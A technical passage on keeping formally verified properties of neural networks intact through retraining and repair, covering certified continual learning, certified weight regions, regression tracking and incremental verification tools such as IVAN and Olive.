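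The algorithm sets each bias to the middle of its range, here about −2.31 and 1.84. The score for "clear of conflict" is then at most 0.58 and the score for "weak right" at least 2.54, so property 3 holds again, by a much larger margin than before. The network's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

This loss is understandable, because a bias changes the score for every input, and the repair lowers the score of the advice that the network should give on the new training data. The midpoint rule probably makes the loss larger than necessary. When Pham and Sun relaxed the limits further, accuracy fell rapidly before levelling off. With limits relaxed three times as far, the rule would set the clear-of-conflict bias to about −5.7, although −1.14 would still be enough. Choosing the permitted bias nearest to the current one would avoid this unnecessary change.

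### What certified continual learning preserved

Pham and Sun tested four kinds of network. The ACAS Xu test used 42 networks with one property each. The digit and photograph networks learned five classes and then the other five, with new neurons added for the second group. Each of these networks had 25 properties, and each property required one image to keep its label when every pixel changed by up to 0.01 for digits or 0.001 for photographs. The census network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and its ten properties required that the prediction not depend on gender.

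The table gives the number of properties preserved, with accuracy after retraining in brackets.

| Retraining method | ACAS Xu (42) | Digits (25) | Photographs (25) | Census (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37 (89.3%) | 0 (46.9%) | 0 (37.0%) | 10 (81.9%) |
| Certificate samples only | 41 (89.5%) | 25 (75.3%) | 25 (29.6%) | 10 (83.5%) |
| Full method | 42 (89.4%) | 25 (74.7%) | 25 (33.0%) | 10 (82.6%) |
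| Ordinary, with 20% of old data | 42 (90.8%) | 23 (93.0%) | 4 (46.8%) | 10 (84.1%) |
| Full method, with 20% of old data | 42 (90.7%) | 25 (93.2%) | 25 (39.8%) | 10 (84.1%) |

Ordinary retraining lost 55 of the 102 properties, and the full method lost none. But the certificate samples alone preserved 54 of those 55, and clipping was necessary only for the ACAS Xu network described above. The 100% figure is therefore good evidence for sampling from the property's input set but only weak evidence for the rest of the method.

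For photographs, 250 samples from the small sets that the properties cover preserved all 25 properties, while about 5,000 of the original images preserved only four. The original images seldom fall inside these sets. Each set surrounds a single image, which also makes it easy to sample. A few samples might not be enough for a property like ACAS Xu's property 2, which covers every angle and a wide range of distances.

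In some of the five ACAS Xu losses, the property may still hold, because DeepPoly can fail to prove a property that is true. The digit losses are almost certainly real. Accuracy fell to 46.9%, and about half the test images show new digits, so the network must have forgotten nearly all the old digits.

Preservation added little to the training time, which rose from 77 to 84 seconds for ACAS Xu and from 446 to 477 seconds for photographs, and hardly changed for the other two. With 20% of the old data available, the full method reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points on photographs but did not reduce it on digits.

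A certificate does not cover output neurons added after it was issued. If a certified network later learns to recognise 7, the certificate still bounds the scores for the old digits but not the score for 7. The network could then label an image of a 1 as a 7 even though every step of the old certificate still holds. The new scores need their own proof, even if training leaves every old weight unchanged.

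Pham and Sun also retrained digit and photograph networks four times in a row, adding two classes each time. Their method preserved all 25 original properties every time. Ordinary retraining with 20% of the old data did well on digits, but on photographs the number of properties that could still be proved was 18, then 15, 17 and 8. The rise from 15 to 17 means that at least two properties that had stopped being provable became provable again without repair.

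After the fourth retraining without old data, the digit network's overall accuracy was 34.2%. It recognised 64.4% of zeros and 78.1% of ones, which had certificates, and over 95% of eights and nines, which it had just learned. Its accuracy was 0% on the digits 2 to 7, which Pham and Sun had not protected with certificates or in any other way.

### Proving a region of weights in advance

Certified continual learning changes the weights and then checks whether the property survived. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) instead looks, before the update, for a region $T$ of weights that contains the current ones and in which every weight vector meets the requirement. Any later update that stays inside $T$ is safe, whatever data or training method produced it.

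Their requirement is an upper limit $\delta$ on an average score $\phi$, such as the error rate on a task. The best region is the largest one:

$$\max_T \; |T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(\theta', x, y)\bigr] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so they use boxes, which give each weight its own interval. They then use interval arithmetic to run an example through the network with these intervals in place of the weights, to get a range for each output score. If the correct label's lowest score is above the highest score of every other label, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. This takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

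The two-weight example shows how the enlargement works. Take the requirement $-0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2 \ge 1$ and the weights (1, 3), where the margin is 0.8. If $w_1$ can vary by $r_1$ either way and $w_2$ by $r_2$, the lowest margin in the box is $0.8 - 0.6r_1 - 0.8r_2$. Measuring size by $\log r_1 + \log r_2$, the search combines size and safety in one expression:

$$\log r_1 + \log r_2 + \lambda\,(0.8 - 0.6r_1 - 0.8r_2).$$

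The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much the safety condition counts.

| $\lambda$ | Best $r_1$ | Best $r_2$ | Lowest margin in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.25 | −1.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the box is too large and contains violating weights, so $\lambda$ has to rise. At $\lambda = 5$ the box is safe but smaller than it could be. The algorithm alternates between enlarging the box and adjusting $\lambda$ until it settles near the value that just satisfies the condition, here 2.5. The paper prints both update rules with the wrong sign for its own formula. The box should follow the gradient uphill, and $\lambda$ should rise when the bound is violated. The finished box may not satisfy the condition exactly, so a final check computes its guarantee.

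Training then proceeds as usual, except that each update ends with a projection, which for a box moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest end. The box in the example allows $w_1$ from 0.33 to 1.67 and $w_2$ from 2.5 to 3.5, so an update to (2, 3.2) becomes (1.67, 3.2), where the margin is 0.56.

### Several tasks in succession

After the network learns a second task, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region for that task too and keep only its overlap with the first task's region. This is easy because the regions are boxes, with one interval per weight, and each new interval is the overlap of the two old ones. Every weight vector in the overlap meets the requirements for both tasks.

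The intersection always contains the current weights, provided that every update ended with a projection. Let $R_{j-1}$ be the region that protects the earlier tasks, and $\theta_j$ the weights after training on task $j$. Projection ensures that $\theta_j$ lies in $R_{j-1}$. The region for the new task, $T_j$, contains $\theta_j$ by construction. Therefore

$$\theta_j \in R_{j-1} \cap T_j = R_j,$$

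and the same argument applies to the next task. The algorithm includes a stop for an empty intersection, but this can happen only if $T_j$ does not exist, because training inside $R_{j-1}$ failed to reach the required performance on the new task.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced a forerunner of this method, InterContiNet, which uses the same nested boxes. InterContiNet first trains the centre of the new box inside the old one. It then takes the largest box around that centre that fits inside the old one and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. In one test, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task with the fraction set to 95%, which guaranteed about 90.5% accuracy on that task's training data from then on.

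Wołczyk and colleagues tested InterContiNet on the ten digits, learned two at a time. When the network had to choose among all ten, its final accuracy was 40.7% with InterContiNet, 19.0% with ordinary training and 49.4% with Learning without Forgetting, a method that tries to preserve the old network's outputs on the new data but offers no guarantee. When the network was given the pair of digits to choose between, InterContiNet reached 98.9%, ordinary training 96.3% and Learning without Forgetting 97.0%. On a harder test, which used photographs and also gave the pair, InterContiNet reached 72.6%, far below the 93.0% of Learning without Forgetting, the best method.

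Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues object that InterContiNet accepts any valid box instead of looking for the largest one. They also report that its boxes tend to collapse and that it needed learning rates ranging from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$. On two tasks involving digits, ordinary training took 16 seconds, their method took 43 and InterContiNet took 70. They attribute most of their method's extra 27 seconds to computing the region, but that step took only 13 seconds.

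### An average can hide a violation

Both of these methods guarantee average performance, but a property must hold for every input in its set. The earlier network $\theta - x$ must output at least 0 for every $x$ from 0 to 1, which it does when $\theta \ge 1$. If only 90% of inputs had to pass, the certified region would be $\theta \ge 0.9$. Training could then lower $\theta$ from 1 to 0.95 without leaving the region, and the property would fail for every input above 0.95.

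The average is also an estimate. Suppose the guarantee should hold with 95% confidence. A standard bound that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, Hoeffding's inequality, then requires the error measured on $N$ samples to be below the limit by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2N}},$$

which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 1.2 for 10,000. To cover every weight vector in the region at once, the measured error should be the worst case over the region, and the samples should be different from those used to choose it. InterContiNet's guarantee has no such allowance and applies only to the training data.

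*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the average with a minimum over a finite list. Its networks choose moves in small grid worlds, and the list contains every position from which at least one move is unsafe. For each position, the method adds up the network's probabilities for the safe moves. If there are $k$ safe moves and their total exceeds $k/(k+1)$, the most likely safe move has a probability above $1/(k+1)$. The unsafe moves together have a probability below $1/(k+1)$, so the network's first choice is safe. If the lowest total on the list exceeds the largest of these thresholds, the first choice is safe at every listed position.

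In one world, the network learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then was retrained on a new layout of holes, which it learned perfectly with every method. After ordinary retraining, it still chose a safe move at 88% of the listed positions for the old layout, but only 10% of its runs there were safe, so an average over positions can badly understate the damage. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task, kept 94% of the positions and 60% of the runs safe. SafeAdapt kept 100% of both safe.

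The same method could protect a stored set of counterexamples. If the lowest margin over the set is nonnegative throughout the region, no stored counterexample can fail again, even during training.

To cover a whole property, the region must satisfy

$$\min_{x \in X,\; \theta' \in T} m(x, \theta') \ge 0,$$

so the proof has to let the inputs and the weights vary at the same time. Interval arithmetic can do this, but the bounds become looser with both kinds of variation. Splitting the input set into smaller boxes tightens them at a cost. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, and every one needs a bound each time the algorithm adjusts the region. A verifier such as Reluplex cannot take over directly, because it assumes fixed weights. Treating the weights as unknowns brings back the products that made exact repair so slow.

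*SHIELD* (2025) partly addresses this question for classifiers that learn several tasks. It analyses how much an update can change the outputs while preserving previously certified robustness, which is a property of sets of inputs.

Layer-by-layer certificates could provide another way to build such a region. Once every neuron has a fixed interval, each neuron's condition depends only on its own weights and bias. The values that satisfy this condition form a convex set, so projecting an update means solving one small problem per neuron. If all the conditions hold, the property holds for every input it covers.

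The difficulty is deciding how to divide the margin between layers. In the network $h = \text{ReLU}(ax)$, $y = 2 - ch$, with positive weights $a$ and $c$, the property holds whenever $ac \le 2$. A certificate that bounds $h$ replaces this condition on the product with a separate condition on each weight.

| Upper limit on $h$ | $a$ can be at most | $c$ can be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
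| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

If $a = c = 1$ at the start, the first choice prevents any growth in $a$, and the last prevents any growth in $c$. The best choice depends on which layer the next repair must change.

### When the region leaves no room for the next repair

Restricting training to a certified region can also rule out valid repairs. At the weights (1, 3), the two-weight network also satisfies its old requirement, $w_1 \ge 1$. Intersecting this requirement with the box found earlier leaves $w_1$ between 1 and 1.67. Suppose the next counterexample requires $w_1 \ge 2$. The weights (2, 3) satisfy all three requirements, but projected training cannot reach them because they lie outside the region. Failure to find a repair inside the region is therefore not evidence that the requirements conflict. Anisimov and colleagues likewise note that SafeAdapt's theorem does not guarantee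 that the region contains a good solution to the new task.

Restricting the weights in this way can severely limit what the network learns next. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a network on one pair of digits, computed a box of allowed weight values, and trained on a second pair inside it. Accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. The largest box is not necessarily the most useful, because the search can enlarge a box by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needs stay almost fixed. In their experiments, the boxes that worked best for the next task appeared early in the search, so they save several boxes as the search runs.

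Another problem is that interval bounds grow looser with each layer of a deep network, and uncertainty in an early layer passes through all the later ones. The search therefore gives early weights very narrow intervals, which can effectively freeze them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran experiments with photographs and language-model embeddings, but they applied the regions only to a small classifier at the end of a fixed network, so their results don't show that the method could protect a whole large model.

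A small sample of the next task helps a great deal in choosing which weights to leave free. Choosing them this way and freezing the other 82.5% of the weights raised accuracy on the second pair of digits from 20% to 73%. Without such a sample, the best result was about 39%, with wide variation between runs. A repair loop can use this approach by waiting until the verifier has found the next counterexample before computing the region that protects the old properties.

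Room can also run out gradually, since each intersection either shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged. Wołczyk and colleagues found that the box shrank faster when they required a higher guaranteed accuracy. At the lowest setting, they required only 5% of the first task's accuracy, so the guarantee was below 5%, but the network still kept more than 90% accuracy on that task. A strict guarantee can therefore use up room to prevent losses that might not have occurred. The box did not collapse completely in their tests, and a network was still learning after 20 tasks.

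This shrinking comes partly from discarding old data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep 200 samples per task and use them to recompute the region around the current weights. At 95% confidence, so few samples would need an allowance of 8.7 percentage points for sampling error. A formal property doesn't have this problem, because its full input set is written down and remains available. If a verifier could handle regions of weights for whole properties, it could prove the property for a new region before every round, and the weights would not have to stay inside the old one.

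In the two-weight example, this would be enough to reach the blocked repair. Training can move from (1, 3) to the corner of the first region at (1.67, 3.5), where the margin of the new requirement is again 0.8. A new box around this point lets $w_1$ reach 2.33, so training can then meet the third requirement at (2, 3.5) without breaking the others on the way.

Recomputing the region helps only if the current weights satisfy the property with some margin. A smallest-possible repair leaves a margin of zero, so a box centred on the repaired weights, such as SafeAdapt's, has no width for any weight that affects that margin. The repair therefore has to leave some margin before the region is computed.

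## What should be checked after each round of repair?

Unless training stays inside a certified region of weights, any round can break any property, so the checks after each round have to cover the whole specification, including properties the round wasn't meant to change. Some checks take less than a second and others take hours, so it makes sense to run the fast ones first and stop when one fails.

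1. Run the network on the stored set. A failure proves that the network still has, or has regained, a known violation. A clean result covers only the listed inputs.
2. Run a falsifier on every property. Random starting points can reveal new violations, and extra starts at the stored counterexamples cover the places next to old fixes. Every counterexample found joins the stored set. Finding none proves nothing.
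3. Run a verifier on every property. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, neither. A proof covers every input in the property's set but doesn't show whether the outputs are useful.
4. Measure task performance on held-out data, meaning inputs that played no part in the repair. This can reveal that the network has drifted from its task, but it will usually miss a violation in a small region.

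The fourth check, measuring accuracy, takes as little compute as the first. It comes last because a network that violates its specification needs more training regardless of its accuracy. But if a large drop in accuracy would be enough to reject the round, it is better to measure accuracy before spending hours on verification.

Stopping early leaves some properties unchecked in that round. The record should mark them as unchecked, and not carry over last round's result.

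### When to return to earlier weights

A network that fails one of the first three checks isn't ready for use, but it may still be a good starting point for the next round. In the two-weight example, each repair of one property broke the other, yet the weights approached (1, 2), where both hold. A rule that rejected every round with a regression would have returned the weights to (1, 0), where the same repair would have failed again. ISAR can reject every harmful change because it tries a different random change next.

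Returning to earlier weights therefore makes sense when the next attempt will be different, for example by including the newly broken property as a constraint. It also makes sense when the worst margins have stopped improving from one cycle to the next, or when task performance falls below a limit chosen in advance. That limit should be set relative to the original network's performance, because allowing a loss of half a percentage point from each round to the next would permit a ten-point loss over twenty rounds.

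Saving the weights and results of every round makes it possible to go back to an earlier network, which may be better than the last one, especially if the repair loop runs out of time.

### Why the number of satisfied properties can mislead

The following results are invented. "Holds" means that a verifier proved the property, and "fails" means that it found a counterexample.

| Property (invented data) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
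|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| B | fails | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| C | holds | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| D | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Number that hold | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lost since the previous round | – | C | B | C | B |

Each repair of B breaks C and each repair of C breaks B, so the loop has lost a property four times. The total does not show this, because it is the same in every round and would also be the same if B failed all five times and the other three properties were never at risk.

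Three measures help to expose this. The number of properties lost counts those that the verifier proved in the previous round and that now have a counterexample. The number of proofs lost counts those that the verifier proved in the previous round and can now neither prove nor refute. For the stored set $S$, with weights $\theta$ before the round and $\theta'$ after it, the share of old counterexamples that fail again is

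$$\frac{\#\{x \in S : m(x,\theta) \ge 0 \text{ and } m(x,\theta') < 0\}}{\#\{x \in S : m(x,\theta) \ge 0\}}.$$

This leaves out inputs that the previous network already failed, since the round was supposed to repair them. With several properties, the margin for each input is the one for the property it violated.

Suppose the search in round 1 found ten counterexamples to B. If all ten fail in round 3, the repair of C undid the earlier fix, and the loop needs to enforce its stored set more strictly. If all ten pass, B now fails on inputs outside that set, and stricter enforcement wouldn't have prevented the failure.

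Comparing each round only with the previous one can hide a lasting loss. If a property fails in round 2 and stays broken, this comparison counts it as lost in round 2 but not in later rounds. Keeping a separate list of every property that the verifier once proved but no longer proves avoids this.

### Negative flips in ordinary model updates

Developers of ordinary machine-learning models face a similar problem when they replace one version with another. A negative flip is an input that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2020) found negative flips in image classifiers even when the new model started from the old one's weights, and even on training images.

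Overall accuracy can't show how many answers switched between correct and incorrect, because gains offset losses. If a model goes from 800 correct answers out of 1,000 to 820, it may have gained 20 and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 80.

Published negative flip rates aren't always comparable, because papers divide by different totals. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) divides the number of flips by all inputs, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the inputs that the old model got right. The same choice arises in repair, where Lu and colleagues' unprotected repair of the mountain car lost the proofs for 7.9% of the verified regions, or 3.2% of all regions. The 7.9% figure is more useful here because only a verified region can lose its proof.

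Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of the HumanEval programming problems in the analysis. Each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, which was at least 8% of them in every case.

They also tested whether signals that take little compute, such as the new model's confidence or how far its outputs had moved from the old model's, could predict the flips. Several were informative, but none was best for every task and update. These results are for language models, but they are a reason to be wary of rechecking only the properties that seem most at risk.

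*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends negative flips to robustness, the ability to keep the right answer when an input changes slightly. Losing robustness is closer to losing a property than an ordinary negative flip is, because robustness concerns a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits the negative flip rate during an update and separately tracks the answers that the previous training stage corrected. The second measure is close to the share of old counterexamples that fail again.

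### How to record a timeout

An unknown result is neither a regression nor a pass, so it needs its own category. What it means depends partly on the previous round:

| Previous round | This round | Record as |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Violated | Property lost |
| Proved | Unknown | Proof lost |
| Violated | Unknown | Repair not confirmed |
| Unknown | Violated | Violation found, possibly an old one |
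| Unknown | Unknown | Still undecided |

When a property's status changes from unknown to violated, running the new counterexample through the previous round's network helps show when the violation arose. If that network also violates the property on this input, the violation predates the latest round and the earlier search missed it. If it doesn't, the latest round broke the output for this input, although the property may already have failed on others.

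The number of unknown results also depends on the verifier, its time limit and the computer. These should stay the same from round to round, or the number of lost proofs may change for reasons unrelated to the network. A property with an unknown result should be checked again with a longer search or a tighter bound, and the network can't count as repaired until one of these produces a proof. An unknown result alone isn't a good reason to return to earlier weights.

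### Reusing the previous proof's division into cases

Longer searches make every round slower. Incremental verification saves time by reusing some of the work from an earlier proof. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute a quick lower bound on the margin. If the bound is negative but they have no real counterexample, they split the problem into two cases and bound each separately. A finished proof is a tree of cases in which the final cases all have nonnegative bounds.

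The earlier network $0.5 + wx - wx$ shows how the division of the input range can be reused. If a verifier bounds the two neurons separately, an input range of width $d$ gives a lower bound of $0.5 - wd$. With $w = 1$, the whole range from 0 to 1 gives −0.5, but each half gives 0, so the proof takes three bounds, one for the whole range and one for each half. After retraining, the verifier can start with the two halves and skip the whole range.

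| $w$ after retraining | Bounds needed from scratch | Bounds needed when starting with the halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 |

The two halves cover the whole range for any $w$, so the verifier can always start with them safely. It reuses only the division and computes new bounds for the new weights. At $w = 1.2$ it has to split both halves again. At $w = 0.4$ the old division is finer than necessary, so the verifier computes an extra bound.

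Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built this idea into a tool called IVAN. It can split the input range, as above, or split a ReLU neuron into on and off cases. These cases cover every input for any weights, if the network's architecture stays the same. IVAN also removes splits that hardly improved the bounds in the old proof and gives priority to the neurons whose splits helped most. In the paper's small example, a proof from scratch takes nine bounds. Starting from the old tree's final cases takes five, and removing an unhelpful split reduces this to three.

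Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. Its geometric mean speed-up over verification from scratch was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu. The largest speed-up was 43 times, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, and in that case the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28. Easy properties took slightly longer with IVAN, but they accounted for little of the total time.

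Olive, a later tool, reorders the old cases so that the verifier starts with those most likely to contain a counterexample (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*). It identifies these cases by a low bound and a position deep in the tree. One version of Olive always takes the most likely case next, and the other also spends some time on less likely ones.

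The tests of both versions of Olive used 1,445 problems from 15 networks, made from five originals by rounding the weights or pruning them (setting some to zero). With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, Olive's average speed-up over verification from scratch was between 1.7 and 7.5 times on 13 of the networks and between 15 and 36 times on the other two. IVAN's average was between 1.6 and 3.6 times. However, IVAN solved about 100 problems that verification from scratch couldn't finish, while each version of Olive solved about 80 such problems.

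Olive is faster than IVAN mostly on properties that the network violates, because a single counterexample ends the search. To prove a property, both tools have to settle every case, and they take about the same time. Olive should therefore save the most time over IVAN in early rounds, when violations are still common, and little in the final round, when every property needs a proof.

Some other methods reuse work between checks of the same network, so they can help within a round. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records which combinations of on/off neuron states are impossible and skips them in later checks on smaller input sets. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. But retraining changes the weights, which may make a recorded combination possible, so the records can't be relied on in the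 next round.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates, which are boxes of intermediate values that the later layers always map to a permitted output. If a new check reaches values inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a seven-layer network, if 80% of checks match a template, this saves about 57% of the work when they match after layer 2 and about 23% when they match after layer 5, minus the work of building the templates and comparing values with them. Das and colleagues found that templates sometimes slow verification down. Their tool avoids using them when they are unlikely to help, and was 1.13 times as fast on average as an earlier template method.

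### When reuse stops helping

An old division into cases is most useful when the weights have changed little. For changes to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree still works if the size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared weight changes) is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{c\,\eta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the lowest bound in the old proof, $\eta$ is the largest norm of the vector of values entering the last layer, and $c$ is the norm of the property's coefficient vector. If the property requires one output to be nonnegative, $c$ is 1, so with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 10$ the change can be as large as 0.05. The smallest possible repair leaves a true margin of zero, so $\beta$ is also zero and the theorem allows no change. The old tree may still work after a change, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

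After larger weight changes, reusing an earlier verification can be slower than verifying from scratch. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as verification from scratch on all five image classifiers. At 5% it was slower on one classifier, and at 10% on four.

Zhang and colleagues found that IVAN and Olive were both faster than verification from scratch on two photograph classifiers with up to 3% of the weights pruned. At 7% they were about 8 to 14 times slower, and at 12%, 33 to 50 times slower. But both tools were still faster on two digit classifiers with 12% of the weights pruned, so the amount of pruning doesn't reliably predict whether reuse will help on a different network.

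These experiments used rounding, pruning and random changes, not repair. A round of retraining might change the weights less than pruning does, or concentrate its changes on the neurons that matter most to the old proof. Until someone measures this, a cautious option is to run the incremental search and a search from scratch side by side and stop when either finishes. This takes at most about twice the computing time of the faster search, which is much better than a fifty-fold slowdown.
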